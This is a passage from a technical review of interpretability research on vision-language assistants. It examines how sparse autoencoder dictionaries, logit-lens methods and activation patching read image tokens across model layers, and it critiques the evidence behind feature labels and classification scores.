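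The same arithmetic applies to the feature whose label is about cooking recipes and server deployment. It occurs on 30 dolphins and on at most 10% of the other pictures, so it is at least three times as common on dolphins. Chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large, so the feature carries some information about whether a picture shows a dolphin, even though its label is absurd. It may respond to large areas of blue, or to something else that the dolphin pictures share.

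### Cloud computing in the sky

At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing activates on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Pictures of the sky have nothing to do with remote servers, so the link is presumably the word "cloud".

The label may be too narrow. The feature may activate on the word "cloud" in any sense but most strongly in passages about computing, which would explain its computing label. The dictionary trained on the chat model supports this reading. Its most frequent feature for the same class, on 80 of 100 images, has the label 'The word "cloud" in various contexts'.

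Alternatively, the image tokens may actually contain some of the computing sense of "cloud". If Gemma, like GPT-J, has neurons that promote the name of an object in the picture, the direction for the word "cloud" could include both senses. The surrounding words in a sentence usually make clear which sense applies, but no such words precede an image token.

A test on text alone would help distinguish the two explanations. If the feature activates on "a dark cloud over the hills", its label is too narrow. If it activates only on sentences about computing, the image tokens probably contain the computing sense. One could then check whether features for servers and databases also activate on pictures of the sky.

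Either explanation implies that image tokens in the middle layers resemble text that uses the word "cloud" in other senses, as well as text about clouds in the sky. The match rate can therefore understate how much of a picture the model has recognised. A strict judge would reject "cloud computing" as a description of the sky, although the feature probably activates because the model has identified a cloud.

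The book title at layer 6, *The Blue Zones*, could be a similar case. The book is about places where people live unusually long and has no obvious connection with dolphins, but the feature may partly respond to the word "blue". This is only a guess, and the feature occurs on just 25 of the 100 dolphin pictures.

### Sorting pictures with features

To test the features on all 100 classes, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them. An image has 576 lists of feature strengths, one per image token, so they first had to combine these into a single list. One method adds up each feature's strength over all positions:

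$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{576} f(x_t)$$

The other keeps only the $N$ strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero before adding. They also tried binarising the result, which records only whether a feature is active. In the group's later paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, the rule is

$$B_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

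They scored the classifier by macro F1, which gives every class equal weight:

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

$P_c$ is the share of images assigned to class $c$ that belong to it, and $R_c$ is the share of images of class $c$ that the classifier assigns to it.

For comparison, a linear classifier on the single token that marks the end of the image scored 0.48. ResNet, a standard image classifier, scored 0.75, and the assistant's own vision encoder scored 0.85. Chen and colleagues list a score of 0.83 "from LLaVa" beside these baselines, which could be how well the assistant names the class or the result of the dictionary classifier. The second reading fits their claim that the dictionary features recover nearly 100% of the vision encoder's performance, since 0.83 is 98% of 0.85.

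The later paper leaves the question open. It applies Gemma Scope dictionaries to PaliGemma 2, a Google vision-language model, on CIFAR-100 and on images of 102 types of flower and 20 Indian dishes. The group calls these image experiments preliminary. The paper's headline macro F1 of more than 0.8 is for text, and it reports the image scores only in a graph. Adding up all features and binarising them gave the best overall results on images, as it did on text.

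In Chen and colleagues' experiments, layer 10 gave the best scores. Layer 6 did moderately well but needed more features per token, and layer 17 did worse, especially with little training data. Binarising helped most when they kept only the top 3 or 5 features per token. It may help because it removes most of the differences in strength between features, some of which could come from the image tokens' norms.

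Keeping the top 50 features or all of them worked better than keeping 10 or fewer. This suggests that information about the class is spread over many weaker features, since the top 3 at each position might have been enough if a few well-labelled features held most of it. Another possible explanation is that features that activate on nearly every picture took up the top places.

Weak activations are hard to interpret because the labels don't describe them. If Chen and colleagues used the later paper's threshold of 1, a feature with a strength of 0.002 at each of the 576 positions would count as active, because the strengths sum to 1.15. A feature could then contribute to the classification without being strongly active anywhere in the picture.

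### Good scores from wrong labels

The classifier never uses the feature labels, so shuffling all 16,384 of them would not change how it classifies any picture. A classifier could therefore use the cooking feature as evidence for a dolphin.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that good classification doesn't require good labels. They mention an unfinished run on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a macro F1 of 0.49 at layer 6, compared with about 0.001 for guessing. Yet at the same layer, the labels for skyscrapers are about magnification, and those for boys are about interior design and hair. Image tokens at layer 6 evidently contain a lot of information about the class, most of which the labels don't describe.

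Much of the information about the picture was already in the vision encoder's output. A high score for the dictionary classifier therefore shows that most of it remained after the projector, about ten layers of the language model and the dictionary's encoder. This is a finding about the assistant, but the classifier could score well even if the dictionary's features had no particular meaning.

An obvious control is a dictionary encoder with random weights. The encoder turns 2,048 numbers into 16,384, and multiplying by a random matrix of that size loses no information. Setting the negative outputs to zero loses some, but with so many outputs, a linear classifier might still do well. If it scored 0.8 on random features, the trained dictionary's result would be almost no evidence of what it learned in training.

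Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind on text in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder kept close to its random starting point. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 at detecting known concepts, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. On an automated test of how well the features could be described in words, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90.

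The second comparison is also a warning about labels, but it weakens the evidence from dolphins less than it might seem to. Suppose a random direction activates on text about the sea, which gives it its label, and also on pictures of dolphins. The model may not use this direction, but the image tokens for dolphins still resemble the activations for text about the sea. The progression from cooking recipes to underwater animals is therefore reasonable evidence that image tokens come to resemble relevant text, even if the dictionary hasn't found the features the model uses.

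The raw-activation baseline is also too weak to show an advantage for the dictionary, because its score of 0.48 uses one token while the dictionary classifier combines 576. A fairer baseline would sum the raw activations at the same 576 positions and train the same classifier on the result. In the multilingual toxicity test in the later paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.794 and raw activations scored 0.792. In a post announcing the paper, the group behind it calls the dictionary "a big adapter" on top of the residual stream, which is a sensible description of its role in a classifier.

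A successful classifier also doesn't identify a unique set of important features. In the later paper's text experiments, the 20 features most useful to the classifier differed from the 20 whose average activation differed most between the classes, and the overlap between the two sets disappeared as the training data grew. Someone who reads the labels of the top features as an explanation could therefore get a different explanation from each method.

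Sensible labels don't show that the language-model sparse autoencoders fit image tokens well overall, because looking for the features most common in one class of images may tend to select those that kept their meaning after fine-tuning.

Even if Chen and colleagues had reported a low reconstruction error, it wouldn't have validated the features either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of dictionary on them. When the directions varied realistically in how often they occurred, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions.

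Even a correctly labelled feature may play no part in the assistant's answer. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* raises this concern about a feature for pies in an image classifier. The feature could be a side effect of recognising a pie and have no influence on the result. Changing the feature and observing the output is a more direct test. In the informal experiment on llava-gemma-2b, the experimenter subtracted a feature for "loyal companions, specifically dogs" while the assistant described a photograph of a small dog. The assistant instead described a person's hands holding a cell phone. The description was inaccurate as well as missing the dog, so the subtraction may simply have disrupted the activations. Subtracting an unrelated feature with the same strength would show whether the effect was specific to dogs.

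## Are early image tokens unreadable to the model, or only to the dictionary?

Text dictionaries reconstruct early image tokens badly, and the labels they assign rarely fit the picture. The language model may not yet be able to use these tokens as concepts and may have to convert them first. Or the tokens may already express concepts, but in a form that a dictionary trained on text from the same layer doesn't cover. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Early image tokens seem to have word-like content that resembles text activations from the middle layers, which a same-layer dictionary would miss. But the early layers of LLaVA-style models can't do everything with these tokens that they do with words.

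### Decoding with the output vocabulary

The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to an activation from an earlier layer. At image position $i$ and layer $l$, it works as follows:

1. Take the activation $h_i^l$ from the residual stream.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives every entry a score, $z = W_U\,h_i^l$.
3. Rank the entries by score.
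4. Check whether the top entry describes the patch at that position.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied this to LLaVA-1.5 and found that image tokens in the later layers often decode to words for what their patches show. They measured this on 170 photographs with a large object. For each photograph, they picked the layer with the most correct names, on average layer 25.7 of 33. At the chosen layers, the top entry named the object at 23.7% of the positions covering it.

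Picking the best layer for each photograph inflates the figure somewhat, and three-quarters of the positions still lack the right name. Some of those may still be decoded correctly, because the top entries were often more specific than the object's class. On a patterned sweater, for example, they included "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross". The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B gave 6.5%. The best layer was again near the end, though a few early image tokens also decoded correctly.

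*Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows the same progression in LLaVA. Image tokens from a plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

These results suggest, but don't establish, that the model converts image tokens into concepts as they pass through its layers. The lens is biased towards late layers, which is why Venhoff and colleagues used dictionaries instead. An early image token could represent "plate" in a form that the lens decodes to nonsense.

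Even in later layers, the lens can pick up the model's prediction of the next word instead of the content of the patch. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, a picture of written text, the patch for the word "couch" decodes to "potato". Neo and colleagues found numbers, possibly object counts, at background positions. When they replaced the image tokens there before the first layer, the numbers still appeared, so the language model had probably produced them itself.

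The tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens, is meant to fix the problem in early layers by training a small correction for each layer. Krojer and colleagues trained these corrections on image tokens from four of their assistants. The share of image tokens with a relevant word among the top five rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one assistant and fell in the other three. But the corrections are trained to predict the final layer's output, so they may fail because that output isn't a description of the patch. The logit lens results therefore favour neither explanation for the early layers.

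### Removing an object before the first layer

Neo and colleagues also tested whether information about an object is located at the object's own positions when the image tokens enter the language model. They replaced selected image tokens with the average image token and checked whether LLaVA-1.5 still recognised the object. The table shows how often a correct response became incorrect.

| Image tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture | "Is there a … in this image?" | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
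|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Most important by a gradient method (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large norm (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The unrounded percentages in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 pictures, although the filtered dataset had 4,318. The contrast with random tokens is large enough to hold even with so few pictures, and another assistant, LLaVA-Phi, showed even larger drops for the object and its adjacent patches.

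The experiment shows where the information is, but not what form it takes. Covering the object's pixels with noise also stops the model from recognising it, so the pixels would pass the same test. Neo and colleagues kept only pictures where this happened.

A further experiment blocked attention from the object and its adjacent patches to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, but blocking in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of its normal level. This late transfer doesn't show that early image tokens are unusable, because text models also tend to refine information at a subject's own position before moving it to the last one.

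### Comparing image tokens with text from many layers

Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares image tokens with stored text activations instead of with the output vocabulary. They ran about 3 million short picture descriptions through the language model and stored activations from eight layers, keeping up to 20 for each vocabulary entry at each layer. For an image token from any layer, LatentLens searches all eight stored layers for the five activations with the highest cosine similarity. The words at those positions serve as the image token's description.

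Across 15 assistants, the judge accepted at least one of LatentLens's five words for 68% of image tokens on average, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the input word embeddings. In the nine assistants that Krojer and colleagues trained with frozen language models, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the input. The logit lens scored below 25% in the early layers of all nine.

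These nine assistants use a three-layer projector, while the frozen Gemma experiment used a linear one. But when Krojer and colleagues replaced the three-layer projector with a single matrix in one assistant, the score changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Unfreezing the language model during training raised the score by 5.5 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a tuned language model, also scored well above its logit-lens result.

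Because all the stored text describes pictures, even a poor match will return a visual word, which a lenient judge might accept. The low score for a barely trained projector suggests this effect is limited. But the judge also accepted generic words for the top/bottom projector, so some of the 68% may be uninformative too.

For the dictionaries, the most relevant result is which layers the matching text comes from. With OLMo-7B and the vision encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input come from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most come from layer 16, whatever layer the image token is from. Krojer and colleagues call this jump from the input to later layers the Mid-Layer Leap, and LLaVA-1.5 and five other existing assistants show a similar one.

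They explain this by how little image tokens change between layers. In the frozen models, an image token's cosine similarity to its input often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while a text token's often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. The vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so image tokens may start out in a state that text tokens reach only after several layers.

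A shared direction could also produce the jump. If all text activations at layer 16 share a direction with the image tokens, the closest matches for every picture will come from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few extreme dimensions dominate the similarities, but a shared direction can be spread over many dimensions. A shared direction wouldn't explain why the matching words fit the picture, so the evidence that early image tokens carry word-like content is stronger than the evidence about which layer that content resembles.

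Evidence from a different method supports the same conclusion. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the direction for a text concept such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 and optimised an image until its activations at that layer aligned with that direction. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of animals, activities or seasons.

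This result goes further than LatentLens, because the text direction comes from the same early layer as the image activations. But Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together, so it may have early alignment that a frozen language model lacks. The optimisation also only has to align an image's activations with one direction, so a text dictionary could still reconstruct the rest of the activation badly.

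Both results suggest that the same-layer dictionary is the wrong tool for reading early image tokens. Neither shows that the model uses the content of those tokens, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study effects on the model's behaviour.

### Why a same-layer dictionary would miss it

Each dictionary describes text at its own layer, and at layer 1 a text activation still mostly reflects the word itself, not its context. Suppose an image token from a church tower already points partly in the direction that represents "tower" at layer 16 in a sentence about buildings. If the layer 1 dictionary has no feature for that direction, the token may overlap slightly with hundreds of unrelated features. Many of them would then activate, their sum would be far from the original activation, and their labels would have nothing to do with towers. The dictionary experiments found these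 symptoms in early layers.

A mismatch between layers probably can't explain the Llama results, though. In Krojer and colleagues' assistants built on Llama 3 8B, image tokens stay closest to text from the same layer throughout the model. If the mismatch were the only problem, each layer's dictionary should fit the image tokens at that layer well. But Kravets and colleagues found no layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B where the dictionary fit image tokens well.

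The similarity values suggest why both findings could be right. For Llama 3 8B with CLIP, the similarity between an image token at layer 16 and its closest text activation clusters around two values, roughly 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. The share of an image token's squared length that lies along its closest match is the square of the cosine similarity:

$$0.4^2 = 0.16$$

Even a token with a cosine similarity of 0.4 has only 16% of its squared length along the matched direction. LatentLens works if the right words rank first, but a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation. A dictionary could recover much more than 16% by combining many features, but good LatentLens descriptions don't guarantee a low reconstruction error. Cosine similarity also ignores norm, and differences in norm alone could make the Llama dictionaries fail.

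### Testing a later layer's dictionary

The direct test is to encode early image tokens with dictionaries from later layers. For image tokens $x_i^{(l)}$ from layer $l$ and a dictionary from layer $m$, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU}(l,m) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert s\,x_i^{(l)} - \text{SAE}_m(s\,x_i^{(l)}) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert s\,x_i^{(l)} - s\,\bar{x}^{(l)} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}^{(l)}$ is the mean image token at layer $l$, and $s$ scales the image tokens to the typical norm of text at layer $m$. The published experiments with text dictionaries cover only the case $l = m$. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the full grid has 676 combinations. Venhoff and colleagues have released their projector's weights, and the dictionaries are public, so no new training is necessary.

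No one appears to have published this test for image tokens. Together with the match rate, it could distinguish several possibilities:

| Result for image tokens from layer 2 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A middle-layer dictionary gives low error and fitting labels | The tokens already express concepts, and the layer 2 dictionary was the wrong instrument |
| A middle-layer dictionary gives fitting labels but high error | The tokens express concepts, along with much that text features don't cover |
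| Every dictionary gives high error and poor labels | The early layers have yet to convert the tokens |
| A middle-layer dictionary gives low error but poor labels | The dictionary reconstructs the tokens with features that have the wrong meaning |

The test needs early text tokens as a control, because neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses this redundancy to share one dictionary among several layers. It would therefore be weak evidence if the layer 3 dictionary fit layer 2 image tokens slightly better than the layer 2 dictionary does. It would be more useful to find that a layer 12 dictionary fits early image tokens much better than it fits text tokens from the same early layer.

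There is some reason to expect text from early layers to poorly fit a dictionary trained on a distant layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single dictionary on all layers of a language model, and that dictionary reconstructs text about as well as separate dictionaries for each layer do. For any single token, though, a feature tends to be active at only one layer. A simpler version of the test could use such a dictionary to check whether early image tokens activate features that text activates mainly in the middle layers.

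Even a clear success would describe only the image tokens. The sublayers at layer 3 operate on the activation as it is, whether or not a dictionary from layer 12 can decode it.

### Moving image tokens between layers

Copying activations from one layer to another tests more directly what the model can use. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied Qwen2-VL-2B's activations from layers 2–4 into layers 25–27. Copying image tokens barely changed the model's output, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of about 0.01, compared with 11.36 for text tokens.

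This would suggest that image tokens need little processing after the first few layers. But if the model has stopped using them by layer 25, replacing them with anything would leave the output unchanged. Copying in random vectors would be a good control.

A test on PaliGemma2-10B is harder to dismiss, because copying early image tokens into later layers improved the predictions. Using image tokens from layers 2 to 6 lowered the average loss from 12.26 to 9.77. But both values are very high. If this is ordinary cross-entropy loss, 9.77 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 17,500 for the right answer, so the result may not carry over to questions that the model answers well.

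Copying in the opposite direction, called back-patching, can help too. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) copies image tokens from later layers into earlier ones, so that they pass through some layers twice. In most cases, this raised accuracy more than doing the same with text tokens, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. This favours the view that early layers have trouble using image tokens in their original state. However, back-patching gained little on factual questions in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

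### Recalling facts from a picture

*Too Late to Recall* provides the strongest evidence that the model itself is limited. When recalling facts from pictures, the four LLaVA-style models were 11 to 18 percentage points less accurate than their language models, a relative loss of 36 to 44%. With 1,000 questions per model, the sampling error on a difference is about 2 points, which could explain some of the smaller losses in other assistants but not the losses in the LLaVA-style models.

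To find the sublayers responsible, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the tokens for the subject's name or to the image tokens. They used gradients to estimate how much the change in each sublayer contributed to the change in the answer. In the language models, two groups of sublayers mattered, one in early layers at the name and one in middle to late layers at the last position. For pictures, the LLaVA-style models used only the group at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, used both groups for pictures as well as names.

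Copying the language model's early MLP outputs into the LLaVA-style models corrected 35% of the wrong answers, but that figure is somewhat inflated. Venhoff and colleagues chose the position using a score that favours the language model's answer, and they reported the layer range that worked best. The copied outputs may also contain the fact, such as "Argentina" for a glacier. If so, the correction shows that the early layers failed to retrieve the fact, but not what was wrong with the image tokens.

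In the 7B and 8B models, back-patching put image tokens from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. It corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than copying the language model's outputs to random positions did. If the only problem were that image tokens develop too late, giving the early layers later-layer tokens should have helped more. One possible reason it didn't is that the early MLPs learned to retrieve facts from text as represented in early layers, and image tokens don't take that form at any layer.

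Venhoff and colleagues also asked the assistants to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering, which lets the early layers process a written name. The table gives the percentage of questions the assistants answered correctly.

| Assistant | From name | From picture | From name, reasoning first | From picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
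| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE (Llama-3.1-8B) | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |

The gap closed in Pixtral-12B and halved in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but it stayed at 18 points in LLaVA-MORE and grew in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smallest model. Venhoff and colleagues attribute that model's decline partly to less structured responses. For some models, the results support their explanation that the gap comes from a missing written name, but that can't be the only cause.

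They also argue that the projector's output is misaligned with language from the start, because its cosine similarity to word embeddings averages only 0.06 to 0.08. That comparison uses the input embeddings, so it wouldn't detect a resemblance to the model's middle-layer representations of text.

The factual-recall results therefore favour the view that early layers can't use image tokens as they use names, while LatentLens suggests that the tokens have word-like content from the start. Both can be true, because a patch may resemble text about ice or mountains long before the model has combined enough patches to identify the Perito Moreno Glacier. And if early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers, they may be in the wrong form for both the early MLPs and the early dictionaries. Running the cross-layer test on pictures of famous places would help separate these explanations by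 showing whether early image tokens activate features for the specific place or only for the kind of place it is.

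## What does a dictionary trained on image activations find that a text dictionary misses?

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on assistants' activations, including those at image positions. These dictionaries have many features for colours, shapes and patterns, which seem to be much rarer in dictionaries for text models. In the one study that tried both kinds on the same assistant, the dictionary trained on images and text also reconstructed activations better. But it used about twice as many features per token, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from training on images.

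### Reconstruction

In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three dictionaries on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Two were trained on activations from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. One used activations from Mistral-7B, the language model inside this version of LLaVA-NeXT, and the other used activations from LLaVA-NeXT itself. The third was trained on LLaVA-NeXT's activations on Obelics, a collection of web documents that mix text and images. Each dictionary was trained on about 123 million activations (30,000 steps of 4,096).

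The two text dictionaries, one from the base model and one from the assistant, had nearly the same loss in every test. Changing the training data made a much larger difference. On the assistant, the image-and-text dictionary's loss was 38.3% of the text dictionary's.

Images can't explain all of this advantage, because the image-and-text dictionary's loss was still only 50.6% of the text dictionary's on the plain language model. The image-and-text dictionary averaged 192.5 active features per token, against 94.5 for the text dictionary, and using more features usually lowers the loss. Lou and colleagues attribute the extra features to the image tokens, but their comparison doesn't hold the number of active features fixed. It also gives one score for text alone and one for text with images, which doesn't isolate the image positions.

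It's also unclear what the loss measures. The paper defines it as a squared distance, but its graphs show a non-zero loss for the original activations, which would be zero under that definition. The graphs may instead show the model's prediction loss after splicing.

The text dictionary failed much more badly on Chameleon-7B, a model that converts images into discrete tokens like those for words. It activated an average of 24,758 features per token, compared with 50 for the image-and-text dictionary, and did worse than setting the activations to zero. On Anole-7B, a variant of Chameleon, a text dictionary also did worse than zero, even though it activated only 62 features.

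*Line of Sight* tests whether the reconstructions are good enough for the assistant to keep working. Rajaram and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of a LLaVA-NeXT model based on Vicuna 7B. They used activations from 1.2 million captioned pictures and mixed image and text tokens in each batch. About 5 of each dictionary's 32,768 features are active on an average token, compared with about 50 in Llama Scope.

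They describe the loss recovered on held-out captions as fairly competitive with that of text-only dictionaries. They also tested the dictionaries on three sets of visual questions, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. When they replaced only the image tokens with their reconstructions, accuracy fell slightly. When they replaced every token, accuracy fell to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They suspect that the dictionaries were trained on too little text like the multiple-choice questions in these tests, since the training data was mostly captions with simple instructions. A public text dictionary is trained on far more varied text, so it may be the better choice at text positions.

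The small drop for image tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. In another experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at a single layer and scored how coherent the assistant's description was. After layer 12, this barely changed the score. If the assistant barely needs the image tokens at layers 16, 20 and 24, even a poor reconstruction there would do little harm, and only layers 8 and 12 really test it. The coherence score could miss some damage, because a fluent description of the wrong scene would still score well. But targeted changes to the image tokens at later layers also had less effect on the answers, which suggests that the assistant relies on them less there.

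### Labels written from pictures

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, used a larger assistant to label the features of a new dictionary. Their dictionary has 131,072 features, with a Top-K rule that keeps 256 active. It covers layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT based on Llama 3. Doubling the number of features didn't lower the loss. They labelled each feature as follows:

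1. Run 46,684 pictures through the assistant and average the feature's activation over the 576 image tokens of each picture.
2. Take the five pictures with the highest averages.
3. Black out everything except the patches where the feature is most active.
4. Ask LLaVA-OneVision-72B what the visible regions have in common, with the option of replying that it can't find a pattern.

One feature got a label about French fries, for example, and another a label about railway tracks. To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had a segmentation system outline whatever the label describes. They then compared the outlined area $S$ with the area $A$ where the feature is active:

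$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

At an IoU (intersection over union) of 0.20, two areas of equal size share a third of their surface. Randomly chosen pictures gave an overall IoU of about 0.005. The evaluation also included CLIP scores and judgments from GPT-4o and human experts on whether the labels fit.

| Type of concept | IoU | CLIP score (random pictures) | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by experts |
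|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 (18.1) | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 (18.2) | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 (18.1) | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 (18.1) | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 (18.4) | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 (19.6) | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 (18.2) | 89% | 75% |

The experts accepted fewer labels than GPT-4o did, which is another sign that language-model judges are lenient. The experts' percentages for individual types are rough because two experts checked 10 labels per type, so 60% means 12 of 20 judgments.

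The IoU and CLIP scores are also computed on the same five pictures that were used to produce the label. This makes the test easier than the one for text dictionaries, whose labels come from text but are tested on pictures. Scoring the new labels on other pictures would make the two tests more comparable.

Zhang and colleagues also trained dictionaries at layers 8, 25 and 32 and examined 100 features. The CLIP score rose with depth, from 22.8 to 24.9 to 26.6, and even the layer 8 score was well above the 18.2 for random pictures. Image tokens at layer 8 therefore seem to have some structure that people can name, although text dictionaries give mostly poor labels at that depth. This is tentative because these dictionaries kept 4,096 features active, as many as the activation has dimensions, so they were hardly sparse.

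Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tested the same dictionary's labels more strictly. They looked at its first 5,000 features, 1,391 of which had labels from the original method. They used CLIP to rank how well each label fit its own pictures compared with the other labels. The feature's own label ranked first in 15% of cases and in the top five in 31%.

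These figures are consistent with the experts' 75%, because the experts judged whether a label was true and the ranking measures how specific it is. A label such as "blue areas" can be correct and still rank below hundreds of others because it fits so many pictures. Many of the labels seem to be true but vague.

Lanza and colleagues then gave the labelling model the question and answer that came with each picture, and blurred the inactive patches for the CLIP test. Each feature's own label ranked first in 45% of cases and in the top five in 79%. Some of this gain may be artificial. They produced fewer than half as many visual labels, so each label probably had fewer competitors. The labelling model could also have learned what the picture shows from the question and answer, even if the feature doesn't respond to it.

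Training on images doesn't seem to have made the new dictionary's features harder to interpret on text. A language model that had to predict from a feature's label which sentences activate it scored 0.78 on the new dictionary, compared with 0.76 on a text dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and 0.81 on one for Llama 3.1 8B.

To see whether the labelled features affect the answer, Zhang and colleagues raised the activations of 100 object features, one at a time, while the assistant described a blank white picture. Only 11 changed the description.

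### Do pictures and words share features?

For each sampled feature, Rajaram and colleagues had human raters describe its text activations and its image activations separately, then decide whether the descriptions matched. Features whose descriptions matched counted as multimodal. A label written from text can correctly describe a feature's image activations only if the feature is multimodal.

The share of multimodal features rose with depth, and the model's individual neurons showed the same trend. This is evidence for delayed alignment that doesn't rely on a text dictionary. However, the raters saw at most 25 features per layer, so a share near one half has a standard error of at least 10 percentage points. They also found the dictionary's features only slightly easier to interpret than the neurons, so it is unclear how much the dictionary adds.

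Lanza and colleagues provide a rougher count for layer 25. Of their 5,000 features, 249 had both a visual and a text label, and for 132 of these the two labels had a similarity above 0.8. Those 132 are about a fifth of all the features with a visual label. By this measure, text alone would have given the wrong label, or none, for the other four fifths. But the share depends heavily on the cutoff. It is about a third at 0.7 and 3 to 4% at 0.9. The text examples also came only from conversations about pictures, so some features may have a meaning in ordinary text that doesn't appear in this sample.

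In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap in LLaVA-1.5. They trained a dictionary on middle-layer activations from the model as it captioned ImageNet pictures. They then asked the model to define a concept ("What is a clock?") without a picture, and to describe a picture of the same thing without naming it. For nearly every class they examined, the two tasks strongly activated many of the same features.

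But the features for the picture came from the assistant's written response, not from the image tokens. The test compares two pieces of text about clocks, which would share features even if the image tokens shared none with text. It does show that information from the picture reaches the words of the answer as features also found in other text. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary.

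Steering experiments provide better evidence that the two kinds of token differ. For 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average image-token activation for one class from that for the other, then added the resulting steering vector to the image tokens of a new picture. When they added a "pizza" vector to a picture of hay bales on a farm, the assistant described a picnic, so the steering changed the subject but kept the outdoor setting. The vectors worked best in the early to middle layers.

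They also tried vectors derived from text, using either the output-vocabulary vectors for the two class names or the activations of those names at the same layer. Neither did better than random vectors at any strength they tried. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that text features become more common in image tokens in the later layers, by which point the assistant no longer uses those tokens to write its description.

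This doesn't rule out every text direction. The experiment used text activations only from the steered layer, but early image tokens may resemble text from the middle layers, as LatentLens suggests. Adding a text vector from layer 16 to image tokens at layer 8 would test this.

The dictionary trained on both kinds of token expressed the image-derived vectors well with fewer than 100 features, and 20 were enough to steer about as well as the full vector. Random vectors needed more features. One could run the same test with a text dictionary. If it needed many features to express an image-derived vector, that would mean it lacks features for directions that control what the assistant describes. This test would avoid the problem of image-token norms because it depends only on the vector's direction.

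### Colour, texture and position

Zhang and colleagues see the large number of low-level visual features as a key difference from dictionaries for language models. These features respond to basic properties such as colour, shape and pattern, and often activate strongly across many pictures. For a picture of smiling emojis, the happiness feature ranked 78th, behind many low-level ones.

This is a problem for the match rate, which uses only the three strongest features. In a dictionary like this one, those three might represent a colour and two shapes, even if the 78th strongest represents the picture's subject. A text dictionary has to represent the same colours and shapes with features learned from text, so its strongest features could have irrelevant labels.

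Text dictionaries can probably detect these properties, since language models have words for "striped" and "red", and the logit lens finds some words of this kind at image positions in LLaVA. They are most likely to miss visual properties that people rarely write about, such as a particular curve or the way light fades across a surface. Such properties are also hard to label from pictures. Colour has the weakest results in the table, with a CLIP score only 0.7 above random. Its low IoU could partly reflect the segmentation system, which may outline objects better than areas of a single colour.

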